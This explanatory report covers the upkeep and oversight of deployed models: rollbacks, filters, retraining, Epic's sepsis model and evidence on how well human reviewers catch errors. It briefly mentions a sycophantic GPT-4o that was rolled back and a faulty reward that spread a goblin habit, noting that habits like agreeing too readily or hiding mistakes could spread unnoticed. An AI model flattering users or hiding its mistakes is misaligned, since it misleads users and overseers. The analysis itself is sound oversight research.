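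The cause of a fault determines which responses can work. A rollback helps when a recent change to the system caused the fault, as with the sycophantic GPT-4o. It does not help against concept drift, because every earlier version of the bank's model is at least as outdated. The bank then needs to retrain the model, and may need stricter lending rules or more loan officers until it has enough new labels.

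Before the team knows the cause, it makes sense to start with a quick response that it can undo and that affects as few people as possible. Engineers at five of the companies in the interviews kept an older or simpler model ready as a fallback. One accepted the financial loss of switching to a "less economic model" because keeping some model running was important. Six described using a separate model for each customer, so that a fault in one customer's model did not stop the service for the others.

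The effects of a response can last after the response is reversed. The bank can switch its model back on within minutes, but an applicant it turned away in the meantime may have lost the house they wanted to buy.

### Filters that nobody dares remove

Filters are attractive because they restore service without a new model. At one small company, a model that picks out names in text kept missing the Egyptian president's name, which has many spellings. Retraining would have meant relabelling all the training data, so an engineer added a rule that matched similar spellings. Another company's customer-service chatbot sometimes made up a business's opening hours, so engineers blocked any suggested reply that contained a time. This also blocked correct times, but a missing suggestion does less harm than a wrong one that sends a customer to a closed shop.

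Each filter is sensible when someone adds it, but Shankar and colleagues found that they build up into what engineers call a "pipeline jungle". One engineer at a large company said that removing filters was too risky, even after the model had improved, because it might cause unforeseeable failures elsewhere.

Suppose the bank's income model sometimes reads a yearly salary as a monthly one. An engineer adds a rule that divides any monthly income above 20,000 by 12. A year later, a better model reads salaries correctly, so the rule now affects only people who really earn that much, and turns a monthly income of 24,000 into 2,000. Removing the rule could cause a new fault if another team has since built a fraud check that treats any income above 20,000 as an error. The check would start rejecting those same people, and nobody may notice the conflict until the rule is gone.

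Anthropic's experience with its December 2024 workaround shows that this caution can be justified. The engineers removed the workaround because they had fixed the problem it was for, but removing it exposed another bug.

Leaving every filter in place also causes problems, because each one makes the next fault harder to trace. As with alert thresholds, the bank could record why each filter exists and give it an owner and a review date. Before removing a filter, the bank could run the system in shadow without it and compare the results. Software could run these comparisons routinely and report filters that no longer change anything or that mostly block good answers.

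Testing filters one at a time would still miss some interactions. Anthropic's instruction to write shorter replies, for example, caused problems in combination with other changes to the prompt. The bank cannot test every combination, because there are over a million ways to keep or remove 20 filters. Someone who understands the system has to pick the few filters likely to interact.

### How retraining can spread a fault

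Retraining is the natural response to an outdated model, but it can build a data fault into the new one. Suppose the bank repairs its phone app but doesn't correct the records the app got wrong. Its database still shows some applicants as having started their jobs on the day they applied, though many had worked there for years. Most of them repay. When the bank retrains on these loans a year later, the new model may learn that a very short time in a job is safe, and approve people who really have just started work and are likely to default.

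The app would be working correctly by then, so an engineer looking for the cause would find nothing wrong with the current inputs. To prevent this, the bank has to correct or exclude the affected records when it repairs the app. It also needs to keep the last model trained on good data, because an automatic schedule might otherwise replace every sound version before anyone notices the fault.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI's faulty reward applied only to the "Nerdy" personality, but a feedback loop in training spread the habit of mentioning goblins to other modes. The models' own output helped to spread it, because a model trained on an earlier model's answers can learn that model's habits.

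OpenAI withdrew the "Nerdy" personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered words for creatures such as goblins and gremlins out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*. That model never had the "Nerdy" personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed this as soon as they began testing it in Codex. A more harmful habit, such as agreeing too readily or hiding mistakes, could spread in the same way and would be harder to notice because there would be no unusual word to search for.

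### Switching off the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a medical records software company, sells a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour. At the University of Michigan's hospital, a score of 6 or more triggered an alert. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that a hospital committee chose this threshold from Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

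In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, the hospital switched the alerts off because nurses reported too many of them. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later confirmed in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that alerts had risen. They compared the third week before the first Covid-19 case with the third week after it at each of four health systems, including Michigan.

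| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Alerts a day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | more than doubled |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This could explain why a larger share of patients had alerts, but the absence of healthier patients cannot by itself raise the total number of alerts. The new patients must have triggered many of them. The study did not measure how many alerts were correct.

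The hospital's committee on clinical AI made the decision because the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, according to the *New England Journal of Medicine* letter, one of whose authors chaired the committee. This is an example of concept drift. Before 2020, a fever in a hospital patient was a fairly good sign of a bacterial infection, but in April 2020 it often meant Covid-19.

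The committee could instead have raised the threshold enough to cut alerts by 30 percent, which would have brought the total in the 24 hospitals back to its old level. But a higher threshold removes the alerts with the lowest scores, whatever the patient's illness. If Covid-19 patients had high scores, their alerts would have continued, and the hospital would have lost some alerts for patients with bacterial sepsis.

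An outside validation published in 2021, a year after the decision, suggested that the hospital had lost little by switching the model off. It covered nearly 40,000 hospital stays at Michigan in 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* summarises the results. The model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, was 63 percent. Epic had reported 76 to 83 percent, and guessing gives 50. Only 12 percent of the patients with an alert had sepsis, so staff would have to examine eight patients to find one case. The model missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis. In only 7 percent of cases, it identified a patient with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated promptly.

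The gap between the two AUC figures came largely from the definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on such a test by recognising that a doctor already suspects sepsis. Kamran and colleagues measured this effect in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. The AUC was 0.87 with all scores up to discharge, 0.62 with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also excluded scores from after treatment had begun.

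The pandemic had therefore drawn attention to a weak model's faults. The nurses noticed the number of alerts, but they could not easily have noticed the two thirds of sepsis cases in which the model gave no alert. Finding those cases required a study that defined sepsis carefully.

The hospital switched the model off only temporarily, although the letter says it decommissioned the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hospital was again using the original version for alerts before it adopted version 2 in November 2024. Epic had released version 2 in 2022. It uses a different type of model, which each hospital can adjust to its own patients. The study compared both versions in 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems, setting each threshold to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

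| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of patients with an alert who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Version 2 was better at every site, but most alerts were still false. At Michigan, which had version 2's lowest figures, about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis. The score threshold needed to catch 60 percent of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or get far too many alerts. These results leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because version 2 is unreliable for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases.

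Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested version 2 of the sepsis model in shadow mode at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. Its AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three standard definitions of sepsis. At a threshold that caught 82 percent of cases under the definition used in training, 11 percent of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about nine flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

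Neither study tested whether the alerts saved lives. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health care organisations were using version 2, while more than 100 still used the original.

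## Reviewing single decisions before they take effect

The University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts because there were too many. An organisation can instead keep a model running and use real-time oversight, in which a reviewer checks each output before anyone acts on it. At the example bank, a loan officer would read every application that the model recommends approving, and could stop the loan.

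The reviewer has to notice that an output may be wrong, judge correctly whether it is, and override it in time. Any of these steps can fail. An officer in a hurry may miss that a payslip has someone else's name on it. Another may notice an unusual income and wrongly conclude that it is false. A third may reach the right conclusion only after the bank has paid out the money.

The Boeing 737 MAX is an extreme case of an override that failed. Its flight software sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly, and pilots with little training on the software hesitated or struggled to override it. Two planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019. The European Data Protection Supervisor uses the case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) to argue that people and machines do not automatically make up for each other's weaknesses.

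### Automation bias and needless overrides

Two numbers describe how well a reviewer does. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it enough, lowers the hit rate. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Needless overrides are the opposite failure, and they raise the false-alarm rate. Researchers call a general reluctance to follow software "algorithm aversion".

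If the bank tells its officers to be more suspicious, both rates will probably rise. To raise the hit rate alone, officers need more skill, more time or information that the model lacks. An officer who overrides one recommendation in ten at random fails in both ways, correcting only 10 percent of the wrong ones and reversing 10 percent of the right ones.

The share of recommendations that a reviewer accepts is a poor measure of how well the reviewer catches errors. If 5 percent of recommendations are wrong, a loan officer who accepts 95 percent may be rejecting all of the wrong ones or none of them. To measure how often the officer rejects wrong recommendations and how often correct ones, the bank has to know the right answer for some cases, for example by planting deliberate errors among the real cases.

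### When review removes more errors than it adds

Suppose the model recommends 1,000 approvals, and 50 of them are wrong because the applicant cannot afford the loan. An officer with a hit rate of 60 percent stops 30 of these and lets 20 through. If the officer's false-alarm rate is 5 percent, the officer also refuses about 47 of the 950 sound applicants. The bank ends up with about 67 errors, compared with 50 without review.

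Review did harm here because there were 19 times as many right recommendations to spoil as wrong ones to correct. If both kinds of error cost the same, review helps only when

hit rate × 50 > false-alarm rate × 950

or when the hit rate is more than 19 times the false-alarm rate. Even an officer who caught every bad loan would barely help with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, because about 47 new errors would replace the 50 old ones.

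The verdict changes if a missed error costs more than a needless override. Suppose a loan that the borrower cannot afford does ten times as much harm as refusing a sound applicant. Without review, the cost is 50 × 10 = 500 units. With review, it is 20 × 10 + 47 = 247, so the same officer now cuts the harm by half. In general, review helps when

hit rate / false-alarm rate > (right outputs / wrong outputs) × (cost of a needless override / cost of a missed error)

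With the tenfold cost, the hit rate has to be only 1.9 times the false-alarm rate. But someone has to choose the cost ratio, and the people affected may disagree about it, because a needless refusal loses the bank a little interest and might leave the applicant without a home.

The more accurate the model, the harder it is for review to help. If only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and missed errors and mistaken overrides are equally harmful, the reviewer's hit rate must be more than 99 times the false-alarm rate for review to reduce harm. The officer in the example would turn 10 errors into more than 50. Even if a missed error does ten times the harm of a mistaken override, review would reduce the harm only from 100 units to about 90, not counting the officer's salary.

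The psychology magazine In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* poses a related puzzle about how often doctors will recognise the mistakes of an imaginary medical system, DocBot. DocBot is right in 90 percent of cases and doctors are right in 80 percent. If each case has two possible answers and the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to DocBot's, the two will disagree in 26 of 100 cases, and DocBot will be right in 18 of those. A doctor who always prefers their own answer lowers accuracy from 90 to 80 percent. To improve on DocBot, the doctor has to pick out the 8 disagreements in which DocBot is wrong, which takes some knowledge of when to trust it.

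### What experiments on people working with AI found

Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways oversight can be effective. A person can take over when the system fails, can detect its errors, or can achieve "synergy" with it, meaning the two together do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested how common synergy is. They screened 5,126 papers and combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI performed alone and together.

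On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.07 to 0.39), but better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. An organisation that must leave the decision to a person, for legal or ethical reasons, can therefore expect AI advice to help that person. If the organisation is free to choose, it would often have done better by relying on either the person or the AI, whichever was more accurate.

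The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
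| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People did only slightly better than guessing on the hotel reviews, and presumably could not tell when the AI was wrong either. The bird task shows that review can work very well when the reviewer knows the subject. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own judgment, though their analysis did not test this explanation.

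Results varied widely between the experiments behind these averages, and many experiments used online workers or students rather than professionals. The comparison is also strict, because an organisation may not know beforehand whether its staff or its model is better. Still, in over 95 percent of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is close to what a reviewer does. The experiments predate most of the language models now in use. If those models are more accurate at a given task, people will lower the AI's performance in more organisations.

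### Hiring and lending professionals

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether reviewers prevent discrimination. It recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed addition task and, in a separate task, decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done.

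About a third of the professionals decided without a model. Another third got recommendations from a "fair" model that left out gender and nationality, and the rest got them from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two models equally often, but did not follow either very much. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 percent of the time, slightly above chance. Most would have earned significantly more money by following the model, but participants with a model earned no more than those without one. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

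The recommendations still affected who got chosen. Participants without a model favoured women, those with the fair model showed no preference between men and women, and those with the generic model favoured men. The fair model did not remove the bias in favour of some nationalities. Although the professionals ignored much of the useful advice, they were still influenced by some of the discrimination in the recommendations.

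Other experiments found much more compliance. *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, published by HCAMag, describes a University of Washington study in which 528 Americans screened equally qualified applicants for 16 kinds of job. Participants mirrored the racial bias of simulated AI recommendations, even when the bias was moderate. Norton (2026) reports a 90% rate of compliance with biased recommendations in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. When applicants are equally good, a reviewer loses nothing in quality by following the recommendation, which may explain part of the difference. No single rate of compliance applies to all review tasks.

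In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and more feedback on whether decisions had turned out well. Loan officers get lopsided feedback because the bank sees which approved applicants default, but not which refused applicants would have repaid. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The bank could collect such data on needless refusals by approving a few randomly chosen applicants whom its officers had refused, as it might with applicants refused by the model.

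### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Expertise reduces automation bias but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy dropped to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists, 25 percent among moderately experienced ones and 46 percent among very experienced ones.

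These figures give a rough hit rate and false-alarm rate for each group, so readers can work out whether the group's review would have helped. The last column assumes these rates would stay the same with a more accurate system.

| Who decides | Wrong suggestions corrected | Right suggestions spoiled | Errors per 100 if 30 suggestions are wrong | Errors per 100 if 5 are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
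| The system alone | none | none | 30 | 5 |
| Inexperienced readers | 20% | 20% | 38 | 23 |
| Moderately experienced readers | 25% | 19% | 36 | 22 |
| Very experienced readers | 46% | 18% | 29 | 20 |

Only the very experienced readers improved on the suggestions, and only slightly. With a system that made few mistakes, all three groups would have made the ratings much less accurate. In practice, radiologists would probably learn to trust such a system and override it less, so they would change fewer correct suggestions but accept more wrong ones. Mammogram ratings are also partly a matter of judgment, so some of the changes counted as errors may have been reasonable disagreements.

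Wrong advice from a model can make health professionals less accurate than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI support made them ten times as likely to make the right decision, while incorrect support made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided. Non-specialists and junior trainees agreed with wrong outputs more often, so hospitals that expect junior staff to check a model's work are relying on people who are less likely to catch its errors.

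### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Many laws assume that reviewers can do this job. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022), a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, examines 41 such policies. He argues that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies require. He also argues that, because lawmakers treat oversight as a remedy, the policies legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms without fixing them. Agencies and vendors can then adopt a bad system with a false sense of security, and blame the reviewer when it does harm.

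If he is right, an ineffective reviewer can be worse than none. Suppose a welfare office would not let a crude model cut people's benefits automatically. A rule that a clerk must approve each cut might make the model acceptable to the public and the courts, even if the clerk approves nearly everything. The office would then use the model, and some people would wrongly lose benefits because of a rule meant to protect them.

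Good evidence supports part of this argument. In-Mind reports that people feel more comfortable with AI in high-risk settings when a human takes part, and that this can happen even if the person's role is purely symbolic. It is harder to show that oversight rules lead agencies to adopt worse algorithms, because that would require comparing what they adopt with and without such rules.

Green would make institutions, rather than individual reviewers, the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public approved. Before using the algorithm on real cases, the welfare office would have to measure how many wrong benefit cuts its clerks catch and how many correct decisions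 they wrongly overturn.

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) accepts that reviewers are fallible and proposes handling them as democracies handle fallible officials, by building distrust into institutions through measures such as fixed terms and courts. Laux's six principles for oversight are justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limited powers, accountability before courts, and transparency. A reviewer would have to give reasons, serve for a limited time and share some decisions with others. The proposal is based on democratic theory, and Laux does not offer an experiment showing that such reviewers catch more errors.

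Another reply is that reviewers do more than catch errors. In-Mind points out that a person can explain a decision and give someone affected a chance to contest it. A clerk who never improves the model's accuracy might still be worth having if people can bring new facts to the clerk and get a decision changed. But this is valuable only if the clerk has the authority to change the decision and understands it well enough to explain it. In-Mind warns that otherwise people will trust the process for benefits it does not provide.

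The strength of Green's argument also depends on what the agency would do without the algorithm. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI usually did better than people alone. If the alternative is unaided officials who make many mistakes, a reviewed algorithm might be an improvement even though the reviewers add errors. But the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues is an average that covers only the kinds of performance researchers chose to measure. An accurate algorithm can still be unlawful or serve an unjust policy, and reviewers cannot fix that by judging single cases accurately.

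Institutional oversight can be symbolic too. In 2020, Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm that gave about 40 percent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS the group had no power to change the algorithm. Green's proposal avoids this weakness only if the public body that reviews an algorithm has the power to reject it.

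### Showing the reviewer an explanation

An explanation could help a reviewer find the flaw in a wrong recommendation, or it could make the recommendation more persuasive. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases, using a short text and one or two scans for each case. The table gives ranges because the researchers reported results separately for cases with sound and unsound explanations.

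| What the radiologists saw | Model's own accuracy | Followed wrong advice | Followed right advice | Gain over radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 25–31% | 81–90% | 5.0 points (could be chance) |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first on the list | 63–80% | 75–88% | 2.5 points (could be chance) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | 91–94% | 12.2 points |

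Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's mistakes. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with the list of five, which doctors followed far too readily. But radiologists who saw a bare diagnosis rejected wrong advice just as often as those who saw the reasoning. The reasoning's advantage over the bare diagnosis seems to have come from doctors following correct advice more often, and from the model being right more often. When the researchers looked only at cases where the model was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the reasoning had no significant effect.

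The model alone still did better than every group of radiologists. In the group that saw its reasoning, it was wrong in 4 of the 20 cases, and the radiologists rejected its answer in nearly 3 of those on average. They also rejected between 1 and 1.5 of its 16 right answers. Together, these rejections would have improved on the model's accuracy if every rejection of a wrong diagnosis had led to the right one. Because the model alone was more accurate, at most about half of them can have done so. A doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one, whereas a loan officer who overrides a wrong approval is automatically right because the only alternative is refusal.

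Other evidence is less favourable. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly changed how well people and AI did together. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) reports an experiment in which doctors saw a model's reasoning only after they had seen its answer and had a chance to adopt it. The reasoning did not reduce the harm from biased answers, though the estimate is extremely imprecise. A bank that adds explanations to its screens should therefore measure whether officers stop more bad loans, rather than ask whether they like the explanations.

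### Judging before seeing the recommendation

A reviewer who sees the model's recommendation first may anchor on it, meaning that their own judgment stays close to it. Green describes having reviewers judge the case before they see the recommendation as a promising remedy. The loan officer would record a decision before seeing the model's, then look again at any case where the two differ.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders, doctor first and AI first, with 70 American doctors and a version of GPT-4 set up for diagnostic discussion. After both had given their views, the system listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Doctors who judged first scored 75 percent on their own and 82 percent after seeing the AI's analysis. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent, and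 the AI alone scored 87 percent.

The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance, because the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, doctors who saw the AI first did significantly better than those who judged first, by about 9 points. Doctors who judged first could still be misled by bad advice. After they consulted the AI, their scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

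But the trial was a hard test for judging first, which is meant to protect doctors from wrong advice, because the AI's advice was mostly right. When an AI scores 87 percent and doctors score 75, anchoring on the AI helps on average. To find out whether judging first raises the hit rate, researchers would need to compare the two orders on cases where the AI is wrong.

The trial also found anchoring in the other direction, from the doctor to the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the researchers checked whether the AI's supposedly independent analysis contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses. It did in 3 percent of cases when the AI went first, but in 48 percent when the doctor had already typed in an opinion. A second opinion that repeats the first adds little, so the bank's software should produce and store the model's recommendation before the officer enters anything, and show it afterwards.

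The structured discussion in Everett and colleagues' trial may have mattered more than the order. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, in which those with ordinary access to a language model scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring, and attribute their larger gains to how they set up the AI. Doctors were not randomly assigned between the two trials, so other differences could also have contributed.

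### Reviewing only uncertain cases

Reviewers overturn fewer correct decisions if they see only the cases where the model is most likely to be wrong. Suppose the bank sends its officers the 200 approvals in which the model has least confidence, and these include 30 of the 50 wrong ones. An officer with the same hit rate of 60 percent and false-alarm rate of 5 percent corrects 18 of the 30 wrong approvals and overturns 8 or 9 of the 170 right ones. The bank then has about 40 errors, compared with 50 without review and 67 when the officer reviews everything.

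There is little experimental evidence for dividing the work this way. Only three of the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues analysed gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. In those three, people and AI together did better than either alone by 0.22 standard deviations on average, but the margin of error was so wide that the true effect could be negative.

The remedy also depends on the model detecting when it is likely to be wrong. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will refer unusual cases to a person, because it may not detect them or may have no way to refer them. After a change such as the new rule on overtime pay, the bank's income model would give the same confidence scores as before to payslips that it now misreads, so no officer would see them. The bank would still need to check a random sample of the high-confidence cases.

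Other models can provide a warning that does not rely on the first model's confidence. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate and clinically serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 percent interval 1.4 to 13.9).

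The result is encouraging, but half of the recommendations were wrong, so doctors had much to gain from being suspicious. If missed errors and false alarms are equally harmful, review helps at that error rate whenever the hit rate is higher than the false-alarm rate. If only 5 percent of recommendations were wrong, many red lights would probably be false alarms, and doctors might learn to ignore them. The trial also tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so we cannot tell which of them helped.

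### Giving reviewers fewer cases

In 2025, Green told the *Financial Times* that human overseers are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2025). A reviewer who has no time to check a recommendation can only accept it or guess. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that automation bias increases as outputs become harder to verify, which suggests extra time would help most with complicated cases.

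The experiments on doctors and professionals described above did not vary how many cases each person reviewed, so they cannot show how much a smaller workload improves the hit rate. Reviewers may also have performed better in these experiments than they do at work. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' study, for example, had an hour for up to six cases and knew that someone would grade their answers.

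Suppose the bank has ten officers, each working eight hours a day, who together must review 500 applications daily. They have less than ten minutes for each application, although a proper assessment takes half an hour. If the bank sends them only the 100 most doubtful applications, they have 48 minutes for each and could phone an employer or ask for another document. Selecting cases can therefore give reviewers time to gather information that the model did not have, which is one of the few ways to raise the hit rate without also raising the false-alarm rate.

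An officer with enough time may still hesitate to override the system. The EDPS notes that people may fear the consequences if the system later turns out to have been right. If a manager questions every override but never asks why an officer accepted a recommendation, accepting is safer for the officer.

### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer can correct the first, but the effect depends on whose decision is final. The table shows the results for the 1,000 approvals when both officers have a hit rate of 60 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated.

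| Rule | Bad loans let through | Sound applicants refused | Total errors | Cost if a bad loan counts ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| One officer decides | 20 | 47 | 67 | 247 |
| Both officers must agree to stop a loan | 32 | 2 | 34 | 322 |
| Either officer can stop a loan | 8 | 93 | 101 | 173 |

If the two kinds of error are equally bad, requiring both officers to agree before an override makes review useful instead of harmful. If a bad loan costs the bank ten times as much as the other error, the bank does better to let either officer stop the loan. Requiring a second person to approve every override can therefore be the wrong choice when missed errors are the main danger.

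The benefit shrinks if the officers make the same mistakes. For example, two people with the same training may both distrust an unfamiliar kind of payslip. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, in an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases, groups that combined people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI, because the two make different kinds of mistakes. The analysis combined separate diagnoses, so it is stronger evidence for adding an independent opinion than for asking one person to approve another's.

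Requiring two officers to agree doesn't have to double the work, because the second officer reviews only the 77 or so approvals that the first wants to stop. But an officer who knows that a colleague has already objected to them all is no longer judging independently. The bank could mix in some approvals that the first officer accepted, and hide the first officer's decisions until the second has decided.

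## What skilled practitioners add to monitoring tools

A loan officer can correct a single bad approval, but the bank's engineers, analysts and managers look after the whole system, and software does part of that work. The usual argument for giving the rest to skilled people is that they contribute four things. They decide what matters, such as how many bad loans the bank will accept to keep lending to the self-employed. They know the context, for instance that a partner website has begun to pay brokers for each application. They can diagnose faults that nobody has seen before. And they take responsibility for acting, even when that means withdrawing a model that earns money.

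Better software could match practitioners at knowing the context and diagnosing faults. Deciding what matters and taking responsibility depend on authority as well as ability. If a lending model overcharges thousands of borrowers, somebody has to answer to them, however capable the software is. That person also has to know enough to tell when to withdraw the model.

### How people and software divide the work

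Naveed and colleagues give the broadest picture of which monitoring work people do and which is automated. They reviewed 94 sources and classified monitoring techniques by how much of each one runs without people.

| Stage | Mostly software | Mostly people |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Helps to set baselines and thresholds | Choose the metrics and the rules for valid data |
| Observe | Records requests and responses | Help to set up logging across the system |
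| Detect | Runs statistical tests, checks rules, scores replies | Do very little |
| Notify | Sends alerts and helps to produce reports | Look through dashboards |
| Analyze | Calculates which inputs influenced a result | Read logs, examine slices and judge the cause |
| Respond | Blocks forbidden outputs, retrains some models | Approve some retraining and handle other faults |

The automated responses mostly follow rules that people set in advance. Software blocks an output that breaks a rule, or retrains a model when a measurement crosses a threshold, without first identifying the cause. If the bank's software retrained the loan model whenever late payments rose, it would do so without filtering out the phone app's false zeros.

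Some of the manual work may reflect gaps in the tools rather than a need for human judgment. Naveed and colleagues distinguish five layers of a system: data preparation, the model, agents, servers and business results. No source covered monitoring of all five, and only eight covered four. An engineer who traces a bad score back to a supplier's file therefore has to join the evidence by hand. Better-connected tools might remove that task, and 16 of the sources describe the dependence on people as a problem.

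There is also little evidence that the tools work. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 include no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or in controlled conditions, and only nine report an evaluation in live production. Most of the 45 are vendors' websites. The monitoring company Sentry, for example, reports 20 to 30 percent faster incident resolution, which the review counts as a claim without an evaluation. Only two of the evaluations were user studies, so there is even less evidence on whether a skilled engineer gets more out of a tool than a novice does.

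### What 91 practitioners reported

In the 2025 survey by Naveed and colleagues, 77 percent of respondents monitored their live systems. Of all respondents, 47 percent used automated monitoring, 19 percent monitored manually, 9 percent relied on user feedback and 2 percent combined methods. Finding and fixing a problem took 16 percent of respondents less than a day, 44 percent one or two days, 23 percent three to five days, 4 percent a week and 12 percent longer. The question covered the whole process, so the answers do not show whether diagnosis or repair took longer.

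Experience did not appear to influence the choice of technique. Some junior practitioners automated their monitoring, and some senior ones still did it by hand. This is weak evidence against the value of skill, because only about 15 respondents had seven or more years of experience, and the comparison covered methods rather than results. Two engineers can use the same alerting software and respond very differently to an alert.

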